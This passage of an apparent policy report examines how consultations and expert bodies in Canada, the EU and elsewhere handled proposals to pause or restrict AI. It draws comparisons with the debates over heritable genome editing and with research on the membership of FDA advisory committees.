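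The safeguards might delay some systems. The other three proposals would leave the pace of adoption unchanged or increase it, and a tax incentive is poorly suited to preventing premature deployment. The worry and the proposals probably came from different people, but ISED does not say which respondents raised either. Proposals to wait may have been too rare to list, or they may have been common but left out of the summary.

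The conclusion no longer mentions the nurse's objection. ISED writes that adoption should "move beyond pilots to real-world applications", guided by ethical standards. Hospitals use pilots to find out whether software works, so the nurse might well have wanted more of them. On its web page about the results, ISED lists a shift from pilots to "real, productivity-focused AI deployment" first among the adoption themes, and nothing on the page suggests that deployment might come too soon.

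Scassa notes that people who disliked the form could email a free-form submission instead. For the 300 or so papers and letters that did not follow the questions, ISED names five groups of authors: private individuals, academics, businesses, government organisations and non-government organisations, but it summarises only submissions from the last three. The summary therefore leaves out letters from private individuals, such as a parent asking for a two-year halt to AI in schools.

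### Sorting the answers by machine

In what ISED calls a classification pipeline, the four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cleaned the text and sorted the answers into themes and subthemes. ISED also classified answers by question, heading and sentiment, and used a survey tool called SimpleSurvey to look for keywords and topics. After human review, officials drafted the summary partly from the software's wording.

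According to ISED, the method assigned at least 90 percent of answers to the right "intents". If that rate held across all 64,600 answers, it could have misfiled up to about 6,500 of them, enough to hide a small group of calls for a halt. Even correct sorting could hide such calls if the list of themes had no entry for refusal. The software might then file "keep AI out of schools" under education, and a reviewer could reasonably accept that. Attard-Frost complains that ISED did not explain its prompts, its classification criteria or why it needed four models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sorting hid calls for a halt.

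Outside researchers advised ISED on finding "meaningful minority opinions" and suggested using the task force's reports to refine the search. But a search guided by expert reports may miss views the experts don't share. *AI Task Force Common Themes Synthesis* (Geist, 2026) contains the ChatGPT digest that Geist used to compare those reports with the official summary. In the digest, the experts mainly disagree about when to regulate. Some wanted binding rules first because people would not trust AI without them, while others warned that premature or overly broad rules would slow deployment. Geist argues that ISED's summary presents this dispute as a settled agreement that trust matters.

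Some members of the public worried that AI would be deployed too early, while some of the experts worried about regulating it too early. The digest describes both sides of the experts' dispute as concerned with trust and adoption. Geist's comparison is therefore good evidence that officials softened an argument about how to adopt AI, but we can't tell from it whether they left out an argument about whether to adopt it at all.

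BetaKit's keyword count does not fill this gap, because its reporters took their four themes from the government's summary and so would miss any theme that ISED had missed. They found economic growth in 35 percent of entries, ethical harms in 32 percent, environmental harms in 27 percent and productivity in 21 percent. If BetaKit's headline figure for harms, 34.6 percent, covers every entry that mentions either kind of harm, then about 24 percent of entries mention both, and most people who raised one kind also raised the other.

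The questions may also have influenced the words respondents used. BetaKit lists the ten most common word families in the answers, and all but "funding" and "training" also appear in ISED's questions or headings. One is "environment", which officials used in the phrase "business enabling environment", so some respondents who wrote the word may not have meant the natural environment.

Anyone could check how many participants wanted restraint, because ISED (2026) published the answers as a dataset on 2 February. Nobody appears to have published a search of it for calls to slow, halt or ban AI. A keyword search alone would be unreliable, since it would match both "we cannot afford to pause" and "Canada should pause". A researcher could pick 1,000 participants at random, read all of their answers (about 5,700), and record who asked for delay or refusal and in which settings. The result would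 be accurate to within about 3 percentage points for the participants, though not for Canadians in general.

### The boycott and the government's defence

Some of the people most likely to object are missing from the dataset. The open letter announcing the boycott, on BCCLA's website, had 164 signatories at first and 275 by March 2026. The later figure comes from an email that the lawyer Cynthia Khoo sent to ministers. Marita (2026), who had helped with one of the submissions, forwarded the email to a mailing list. Khoo wrote that these groups had stayed out of the October consultation partly in protest and partly because they lacked the capacity to respond.

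OpenMedia (2025), a Canadian digital rights group, refused to answer what it called "biased questions" and sent the minister a letter five days after the deadline. The letter included results from its own survey, which drew 3,020 responses from OpenMedia's community and does not represent the public. Only 10 percent backed the minister's priority of encouraging adoption, while 81 percent backed Canadian sovereignty over AI. Respondents mostly wanted stronger rules, and 61 percent favoured legal safeguards before the release of new models. OpenMedia concluded that Canadians "are not rejecting innovation".

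The boycotters' own exercise, the People's Consultation, opened in January 2026. In the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's launch announcement, one supporter called for "rights of refusal" and another, writing in French, wanted civil society to be able to say no. The organisers gave local groups guides for holding their own discussions, and 12 of the 65 submissions came from those discussions.

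Inviting people to consider whether to adopt AI does not seem to have led many to refuse it. Future of Good describes requests for human rights assessments, for transparency in immigration and policing systems, and for a tax on companies that benefit from AI. Marita looked through some of the submissions and found that they mostly discussed governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright. Neither source counted refusals, so they may be more common than these accounts suggest. But rejecting the government's questions did not necessarily mean rejecting AI.

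The boycott barely changed the number of submissions to the official consultation, since another 65 would have added about 0.6 percent to the total. It probably had a larger effect on the expertise the consultation received, because the signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian sections and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, which could have made a detailed case against particular uses of AI.

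In its defence, the government says the form was only one way to take part. Peter Wall, the minister's director of communications, told the Canadian Press that the process was "broad and multi-channel", with roundtables, informal discussions and continuing contact with researchers, unions and civil society. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that a summary of this kind is meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". ISED also describes the exercise as the largest public consultation in its history.

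The consultation form was mostly about growth, but it clearly did not stop people from expressing scepticism. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported on the day of publication that the results showed "deep skepticism", especially about generative AI. There is less evidence that the consultation captured specific proposals. A critic at a roundtable could have asked for a halt to AI in schools, for example, but ISED's summary does not cover the roundtables.

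In its later paper on AI transparency, ISED left the outcome more open, writing that the national strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes" and that the answers would help decide whether further action was needed. Officials were leaving open whether to make new rules, but they had already settled on adoption as the goal.

### What survey experiments show

Survey researchers have studied how leaving out an option changes people's answers. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott described an experiment in which some Americans answered an open question about the most important problem facing the country. About 2 percent named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Others received a list of those four problems and could also name a different one, and 60 percent of them chose from the list.

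People seem to treat a question as a sign of what the questioner wants to know, so letting them write something else does little to widen the range of answers. That supports the critics of Canada's form. But the experiment also shows that listing an option can inflate the number of people who choose it, since hardly anyone had thought of those four problems unprompted. If ISED had listed a halt among several choices, many more people would probably have supported one, some of them only because it was listed.

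In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering a middle position typically raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the balance between the two sides changed little. In a consultation on AI, "adopt AI more slowly" could be a middle position, though a total halt is not one.

The wording of an option also affects how much support it gets. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62 percent of Americans surveyed thought their country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent of a comparable sample thought it should forbid them, though the two have the same practical effect. An official who asks which uses of AI to ban may therefore hear less support for restraint than one who asks which to allow.

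These researchers questioned samples of the public, and many respondents had no firm view. People who volunteer for a consultation have usually made up their minds, so a missing option probably changes their answers less. It could still affect who bothers to respond.

### Asking where AI should not go

A year before ISED's consultation, Treasury Board officials held one on the public service's own use of AI. They asked Canadians directly where the government should not use AI and which types of AI it should avoid. They received 283 online submissions, 219 of them from individuals. The Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* lists five areas that many participants wanted to keep free of AI: automated decisions in criminal justice, mass surveillance, employment decisions, political decision-making, and eligibility for social services.

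About 40 times as many people took part in ISED's consultation, yet its summary contains no such list. The most obvious explanation is that the two consultations asked different questions, though their respondents also differed, and people may object more to AI in a parole hearing than in the economy at large.

Treasury Board officials softened the option of not using AI, even though the consultation had named it. Participants had told them where not to use AI, but the officials wrote in the same chapter that the government must be "extremely careful" in these areas and must apply AI there responsibly, with strong oversight.

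In the 2023 discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Australian officials asked more directly "Whether any high-risk AI applications or technologies should be banned completely", and what criteria would identify them. z0u (2023), an individual respondent, reproduces the wording. The Medical Republic's *AI overdue for regulation in Australia* soon reported that regulation could include a ban on some types of AI.

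Respondents used the opening to propose very different restraints. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, wanted an "unacceptable risk" category that would prohibit certain applications, which is a form of non-deployment. z0u suggested banning the training or deployment of systems with a nontrivial chance of causing a catastrophe, which is much closer to what the Future of Life Institute had requested four months earlier.

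The Australian Government's consultation on safe and responsible AI received over 500 submissions, more than 20 percent of them from individuals, and 345 people attended a virtual town hall. In January 2024 the government concluded that existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI, according to *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, the government promised to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, and to begin with a voluntary safety standard and an expert advisory body. It did not announce a ban. By early 2026 the country still had no comprehensive AI law, according to BABL AI's *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI*.

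Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared this consultation with one in the United States and one in Colombia. They examined how officials in each country invited comments, what background information the officials provided, whether they tried to reach a wide public, who took part and whether the government showed that it had used the answers. They counted 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. None of the three governments publicised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three "are not listening and responding to public concerns".

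The three governments asked for different things. Colombian officials wanted comments on a roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI adoption, so they had already settled the goal, much as ISED had. More than half of the responses came from academics, and only one respondent was classed as an individual. The American consultation was about AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Restricting their release was a real possibility, but anonymous commenters strongly supported open models, which suggests that officials who raise a possible restriction may also hear from people who oppose it. The agency responsible later advised against restrictions for the time being.

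Aaronson and Moreno's finding suggests that asking a better question is not enough if officials don't explain what they did with the answers. But a government can listen carefully and still disagree, and a lack of published feedback doesn't prove that nobody listened. Canada had much higher participation than these countries. Relative to population, it heard from about 14 times as many people as Australia did, but it never asked them the question about bans.

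### Facial recognition in the European Union

European Union officials considered a moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, then asked the public about one, and later moved to a partial ban. In January 2020, journalists obtained a draft of the European Commission's white paper on AI, which included the option of a temporary ban, lasting perhaps three to five years, while officials worked out how to assess the technology's effects. The drafters thought a ban could hold back the technology and preferred to rely on existing data protection law.

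The final white paper, published on 19 February, contained no moratorium. The Commission promised a public debate about which circumstances, "if any", might justify such systems. But it put the option back in the accompanying questionnaire, in a question about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission had received 1,215 contributions by June, including 406 from citizens.

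| Answer on remote biometric identification in public spaces | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never allow it | 28% |
| Do not use it until an EU guideline or law is in place | 29.2% |
| Allow it only in certain cases or under conditions | 15% |
| Impose further special requirements | 4.5% |
| No further rules needed | 6.2% |

The remaining 17 percent chose none of these. In total, 57 percent wanted either a permanent ban or a moratorium with a condition for ending it. Respondents had chosen to take part, so the results don't measure European opinion, just as ISED's don't measure Canadian opinion. But the Commission had offered each restraint as a separate option and published the shares, so anyone could see how many respondents wanted each one.

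In April 2021 the Commission proposed to prohibit police from using these systems live in public spaces, with exceptions. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to remove the exceptions, but national governments wanted to keep them, and they remain in the final AI Act of 2024. Under Article 5, police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Police also cannot use the exceptions until their country passes a law allowing it.

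The result is stricter than the 2020 white paper but milder than most respondents wanted. It most resembles the conditional use that 15 percent of respondents chose. The prohibition covers only live identification by police, and less strict rules apply to identifying people later from recorded video.

It is hard to tell how much the questionnaire contributed. The Commission had considered a moratorium before it consulted anyone, and the EU's data protection authorities, campaign groups and many members of Parliament later pressed for a broader ban. They might have won a partial prohibition without the questionnaire, but it gave them published evidence that only 6 percent of respondents wanted no further rules.

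## Does the membership or the remit of an expert body decide its advice?

People choose whether to answer a public consultation, but a government chooses its expert advisers, writes their question and often publishes its own account of their answer. If the experts never propose a pause, the reason may be who they are, what the government asked them, or what somebody cut from their text. The reason matters because adding critics to a panel achieves little if the remit rules out restraint, as does widening the remit if every member favours adoption.

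### How the European Union lost its red lines

In March 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, advertised for members of a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* gave the group's general objective as supporting "the implementation of the European initiative on AI". The group would first write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Its remit did not prevent it from proposing prohibitions.

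The Commission planned for a group of up to 30 members but appointed 52. In slides for a European Parliament seminar, Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher and member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta also count trade associations as industry, which brings the industry total to 26, half the group.

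Thomas Metzinger worked with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, on the group's "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that operates in disguise. The law firm Freshfields notes that a leaked draft described these as applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The draft published in December 2018 called them "critical concerns" instead, and in it the group admitted that its members disagreed about how far these areas raised concerns.

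Metzinger blames industry. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. Metzinger said that industry representatives also threatened to quit the group unless the term was dropped. In the same article, Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared.

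Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to Klöver and Fanta, but she told WIRED, in an article reposted as the Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, that the group's work was balanced and did not tilt towards industry. Microsoft, a DigitalEurope member, publicly praised the group for writing of "concerns" instead of "red lines". This shows that a large company liked the change, but not that it caused it. The Commission also defended the membership. In a written reply to Parliament, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, Breton (2022) wrote that the group's work went well beyond ethics and needed companies of different sizes and sectors.

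Metzinger and Pachl are not neutral witnesses, since both wanted red lines and lost, but their accounts agree and nobody quoted has denied the ultimatum. The conflict was more complicated than industry against ethicists, however. Bergmann came from industry and helped to write the list. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also threatened to withdraw unless the guidelines dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

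EUobserver points out that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford. Floridi says that funders have no influence on his work. Many academics without such funding shared his scepticism about superintelligence in 2019. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the same split among the more than 500 people who commented on the draft. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she saw the drafting up close and had some interest in defending it.

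The group's procedure probably favoured members who were willing to walk out. It adopted texts by consensus, and a document meant to unite companies, academics and campaigners would have looked much weaker if any of them had left. The rules provided for a vote if consensus failed. With 52 members, a majority was 27, so the 26 from industry could have blocked a text by voting together but could not have passed one. Members who lost a vote could attach their reasons to the document, but Metzinger had no such right under consensus, and the public learned of his objections from the press.

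### The ban that came back

In June 2019, less than three months after publishing its guidelines, the group asked the EU to ban some AI after all. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, by ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum co-founded, lists a ban on "mass scale scoring of individuals" first among the most striking of more than 100 recommendations. The digital rights group Access Now, which had a seat on the group, complained that the recommendations aimed above all to get AI adopted as widely and quickly as possible. But it applauded the proposed scoring ban and the calls for stronger limits on biometrics and for criteria to define red lines.

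A body in which industry held about half the seats gave up red lines in one document and proposed a prohibition in the next, so membership alone can't explain both. One difference was the audience. Smuha explains that the guidelines were for people who build and use AI, whereas the recommendations were for EU institutions and national governments, which can pass a ban. A company might reasonably object to a voluntary code that declares a product forbidden and still accept that legislators may forbid it.

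Another difference was that industry representatives had little to lose from a ban on scoring whole populations, because few European companies sold systems for it. The AI HLEG had also never really wavered on this point, and wrote as early as its December 2018 draft that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Facial recognition, by contrast, was already a commercial product, and Access Now credits the group only with seeking stronger limits on it. The industry members may therefore have had most influence where a prohibition would have affected products that companies sold.

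The group's advice was not binding, so the Commission could decide what to do with it. The EU did ban social scoring in Article 5 of the AI Act, but by then Parliament and national governments had debated the law for years, and the experts' recommendation was one influence among many. In 2020, two of the group's ethicists who wanted more restraint complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

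The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which also advised the Commission, offers a rough comparison because its members were academics who specialised in ethics. In February 2019 its chair, Christiane Woopen, wrote to the Commission's president that the group had "serious concerns" about the early work on AI ethics, according to Research Professional News (2019). She saw a danger of treating technological mastery as an end in itself. The ethicists, judging the work from outside, were harsher than the mixed group that produced it, which is some evidence that membership matters. But they also had an easier job, since they did not have to agree on a text with members from Nokia and IBM.

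### Canada's 28 advisers

The table sorts the members of Canada's 2025 task force by assigned theme and by the main affiliation given in the official list, the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force*. The business category includes companies, investors, trade groups and start-up programmes.

| Theme | Business | Universities | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 1 | 3 | 0 |
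| Adoption | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Champions and investment | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety and public trust | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **8** | **5** |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Ajay Agrawal counts as an academic but also founded a start-up programme. However one classifies the doubtful cases, people from business made up about half the task force and held every seat on adoption and commercialisation. No nurse, teacher or patient advocate advised on whether AI suited their work.

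Scassa told the Canadian Press that the membership was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies", according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. She also disliked the instruction to members to consult their own networks, which sounded to her like "insider networking". Executives who ask their contacts about AI will mostly hear from other people who sell or buy it. Solomon's spokesperson replied that the members came from diverse regions and sectors. The task force did include a researcher from a public-sector union, the head of the First Nations Technology Council and an executive of LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio launched.

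The members submitted 32 reports, 348 pages in all. A BetaKit reporter read them for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* and picked out three ideas from each member. None of the 84 ideas is a pause, a moratorium or a slower pace, but two would keep some AI systems from being deployed. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto, proposed "no go areas" for high-risk AI. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted "red lines" where a risk is too severe, or too poorly understood, for anyone to deploy a system. Both cited the EU's AI Act as a model. With only three ideas per member, BetaKit could easily have left out a call to slow down, but such a call would have stood out among reports that mostly urged the government to hurry.

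The business members appear to differ from the rest. Dan Debow of Build Canada, a business-backed advocacy group, wanted rules that were "clear and lightweight". Joelle Pineau, of the AI developer Cohere, urged the government to "aggressively tackle" negative public sentiment, treating public distrust as something to overcome. None of the 15 business members included a ban among their three ideas.

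But a member's assigned theme predicts their advice about as well as their employer does. The three university members assigned to safety and public trust, Adeyemi, Wells and the researcher Taylor Owen, all proposed new restrictions. Owen wanted compulsory human review of important automated decisions. The listed ideas of the five university members assigned to other themes include requests such as research chairs, faster study permits and national "moonshot" projects, but no restrictions on AI. Sarah Ryan, the union researcher, worked on education and skills and wrote about training.

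The most interesting case is Sam Ramadori, the executive from LawZero, Bengio's organisation. Bengio had advised on the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so an official looking for someone to argue for one might well have started there. Ramadori's theme was security, and his three listed ideas were an alliance of middle powers to pool computing power and research, a fund to connect start-ups with national security buyers, and "moonshot bets" on local companies. He may not want a pause, or he may have just answered the question he received.

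The numbers are far too small to separate these explanations, and the government didn't assign themes at random, but gave the safety theme to people who already worked on harm. The ministry published the reports in full, so editing, at least, can't have removed a proposal to pause from them. The warnings that Geist found missing from the official summary were mostly about moving too slowly.

### A commission asked for a pathway

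Human genetics offers a clearer example of how a remit can affect advice. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos his laboratory had genetically edited. Any children they have could inherit the changes. The organisers of an international summit in Hong Kong that month condemned the experiment as irresponsible, but said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

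Other scientists thought this skipped a step. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues from seven countries published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, during which no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though laboratory research could continue. After that period, a country could permit a particular use, but only if it gave public notice, examined the arguments openly and found broad agreement among its people.

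That year, the US National Academy of Medicine, the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society set up an International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing. They asked its 18 members, from ten countries, for a framework that scientists and regulators could use to assess clinical applications if society decided they were acceptable. The remit therefore let members find a use too dangerous, but left out the main dispute, which was whether to refuse a use even if it was safe.

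*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. It recommended that each country hold an extensive public debate before deciding whether to allow the technique. It proposed limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in families with few or no other ways of having a healthy child related to both parents. It also proposed an international panel to keep judging whether the science was ready.

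Under either the moratorium or the commission's proposal, a doctor in 2020 was not to attempt heritable editing. The two proposals differed over what would end the restriction. Lander and colleagues made public agreement the central condition, whereas the commission wrote detailed criteria for scientific readiness and left public agreement to others. Critics of heritable editing, among them the Center for Genetics and Society in California, objected that setting out a route to clinical use makes it seem inevitable. The commission's defenders could answer that governments need strict technical criteria whatever they decide, because without them there would be no agreed standard for judging another case like He Jiankui's.

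A wider remit might not have produced a moratorium. At about the same time, the World Health Organization set up a committee, also with 18 members, to advise on how the world should govern genome editing. Its task did not presuppose a pathway. In March 2019 the committee called clinical use irresponsible for the time being, but its co-chair Margaret Hamburg said that a vague moratorium was not the answer. The academies' remit explains why their commission wrote about readiness, but it may not explain why the commission stopped short of a moratorium, since the WHO committee had more freedom and also stopped short of one.

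### The Super Intelligence Force

The remit of the US government's newest AI body leaves even less room to recommend restraint. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work and "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump added that it would protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives. A member could cite that aim to argue for restraint, but would have to show that restraint was compatible with staying in the lead.

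The four named members are all officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Michael was previously an executive at Uber, and Kupor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The group is supposed to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, so advocates of a pause may get to present their case. But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not explain what powers the group would have, so it is unclear whether it could recommend a pause even if its members were persuaded.

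### Research on committee membership

Researchers have studied the effect of membership most closely at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where committees of outside experts vote on whether drugs are safe and effective enough to approve. Everyone on a committee answers the same question about the same drug, so the remit stays constant while the members vary.

In a 2006 article in *JAMA*, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 percent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict of interest. When the researchers excluded the conflicted members from votes on particular drugs, support for the drug fell slightly in most cases, but the majority never changed sides.

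Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied a larger set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011, and found that financial ties had a stronger effect on individuals. A member with no ties had about a 52 percent chance of voting in the drug company's favour. The chance was 63 percent for a member with ties only to that company, and 84 percent for one who sat on an advisory board only for that company. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

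These results are compatible, because a few biased votes rarely decide the outcome. On a committee of 12 members without ties, the expected number of favourable votes is 12 × 0.52, or 6.24. If two of them have ties to the company, it becomes:

10 × 0.52 + 2 × 0.63 = 6.46

The difference is less than a quarter of a vote. A 2020 *BMJ* review of such studies, by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues, also found a difference in this direction. Advisory committee reports were 1.2 times as likely to be favourable when there were conflicts of interest, but the plausible range ran from 0.99 to 1.45, which just includes no effect.

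Industry's influence on an AI panel could be considerably larger. Business held about half the seats on the EU and Canadian bodies, compared with two in 12. Someone with ties to several drug companies has no particular reason to favour one of them, whereas a halt to AI training or a ban on a common use would hurt many AI companies at once. But people from industry also know things that outsiders don't. The economist Danielle Li (2017) studied reviewers of grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health and found that they were more biased towards projects in their own area but also better at judging the quality of those projects. On balance, their extra knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. A panel considering a training pause would need somebody who knows how companies could evade it.

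Members also influence one another, and a recount of votes can't measure that influence. In a 1997 study of challenges to US environmental regulation, Richard Revesz found that the politics of a judge's colleagues on a three-member panel predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own politics did. Appointing one dissenter to an expert body may therefore affect its advice more than a single vote would.

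### Choosing advisers who already agree

Revesz's evidence is unusually good because the court assigned judges to panels more or less at random, whereas governments choose their advisers. A minister who wants faster AI adoption can appoint enthusiasts. Their enthusiastic report then looks like the result of the membership, although the minister's preference led to both the appointments and the report. Replacing the members might change nothing, because the minister could ignore the new ones.

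Selection also happens before anyone is appointed. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who compares the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money does not necessarily change a person's views, but that academics critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. The friendlier academics then become more prominent, and governments find them more easily. The Commission did not pay its 52 experts, and unpaid work favours people whose employers will cover their time. EUobserver found internal documents showing that officials had first planned for more members from civil society and fewer from companies.

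If 10 percent of qualified Canadian experts wanted to slow AI down, and the government had picked 28 experts at random for its task force, the chance that none of them held that view would have been 0.9 to the power of 28, or about 5 percent. So if nobody on the task force held it, then probably either the view is rarer than that among experts or the selection filtered it out. But some members may have held the view and left it out because they wrote only about their assigned theme. An official could check by asking the 28 members whether they want to slow AI down.

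## Why the 2023 and 2026 calls to slow AI were received differently

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter. In September 2026 both briefed the United Nations Security Council and called for international cooperation and common standards for testing models, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). By then both also wanted development of the most powerful models to slow down, and politicians had begun to use the companies' word for this, "pacing". The American government still rejected a pause, but the companies, unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, were not asking for one.

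### Official replies to the 2023 letter

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the letter, which almost certainly left too little time to respond to it. Ministers proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply, and no new law for the time being. But officials consulted on the white paper until June. They asked how best to govern large general-purpose models and whether measuring computing power could help, so anyone who wanted a cap on training runs could have proposed one.

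The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) responds to calls for early legislation rather than for a pause, which its foreword and executive summary do not mention. Ministers accept that every country will eventually need some compulsory measures, and they make a case for binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable systems. But they decline to legislate yet, because "acting before we properly understand the risks" would make Britain miss some of AI's benefits and leave it less able to adapt. A supporter of the pause could reply that ignorance of the risks is also a reason not to build larger models.

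Members of the European Parliament responded to the letter more directly. On 17 April 2023, twelve of them, including the lead negotiators on the AI Act, published their own open letter. They found some of the institute's statements alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for the most powerful models and asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit, but they did not take up the proposed pause.

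Some of the institute's smaller requests did better. It had wanted governments to track large amounts of computing power. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the final AI Act generally places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25. The institute's letter may not have caused either measure.

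The most direct official discussion of the pause took place in the US Senate. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley questioned Altman and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He still objected to the letter's approach and preferred safety standards that a model would have to meet. Blumenthal doubted that scientists elsewhere, or America's adversaries, would stop. In July the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the pause's best-known supporters.

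Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "Insight Forums" on AI that autumn. Among the pause's advocates, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended one, and Bengio and Russell attended another on catastrophic risks. But in the roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024, they recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, and neither proposed a pause nor explained why not.

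At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI that did not include a pause. The British government's main discussion paper for the summit covered the abilities of advanced models and the harm they might cause, but not what a halt would cost or how inspectors could check it. In a separate paper on good practice for AI companies, officials suggested that developers prepare to pause if they lacked the safety measures a model required. Each company would impose this pause on itself, which is much closer to what developers offered in 2026 than to what the signatories of the 2023 call to slow AI wanted.

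### Stops under existing law

While these discussions were starting, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within days. In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, including clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

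The Garante could act quickly because it already had the power to stop data processing and did not have to decide whether advanced AI was dangerous. It could name the company that had to stop, the conditions for restarting and who would judge them, which the 2023 letter could not do. The order was also much narrower, since OpenAI could go on training models and serving users outside Italy.

The US government has used existing law in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The administration had therefore kept some of the most capable models off the market for a time before it said it could not pause AI.

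Laws such as the EU's AI Act mostly apply when a company releases or uses a model. The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers do little to stop a company from training its next model, so campaigners for a training pause need new legislation or the companies' consent.

### From the break-in to the September plans

Company leaders were already becoming more open to slowing AI before the summer of 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office about an earlier bill, quotes several of them. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

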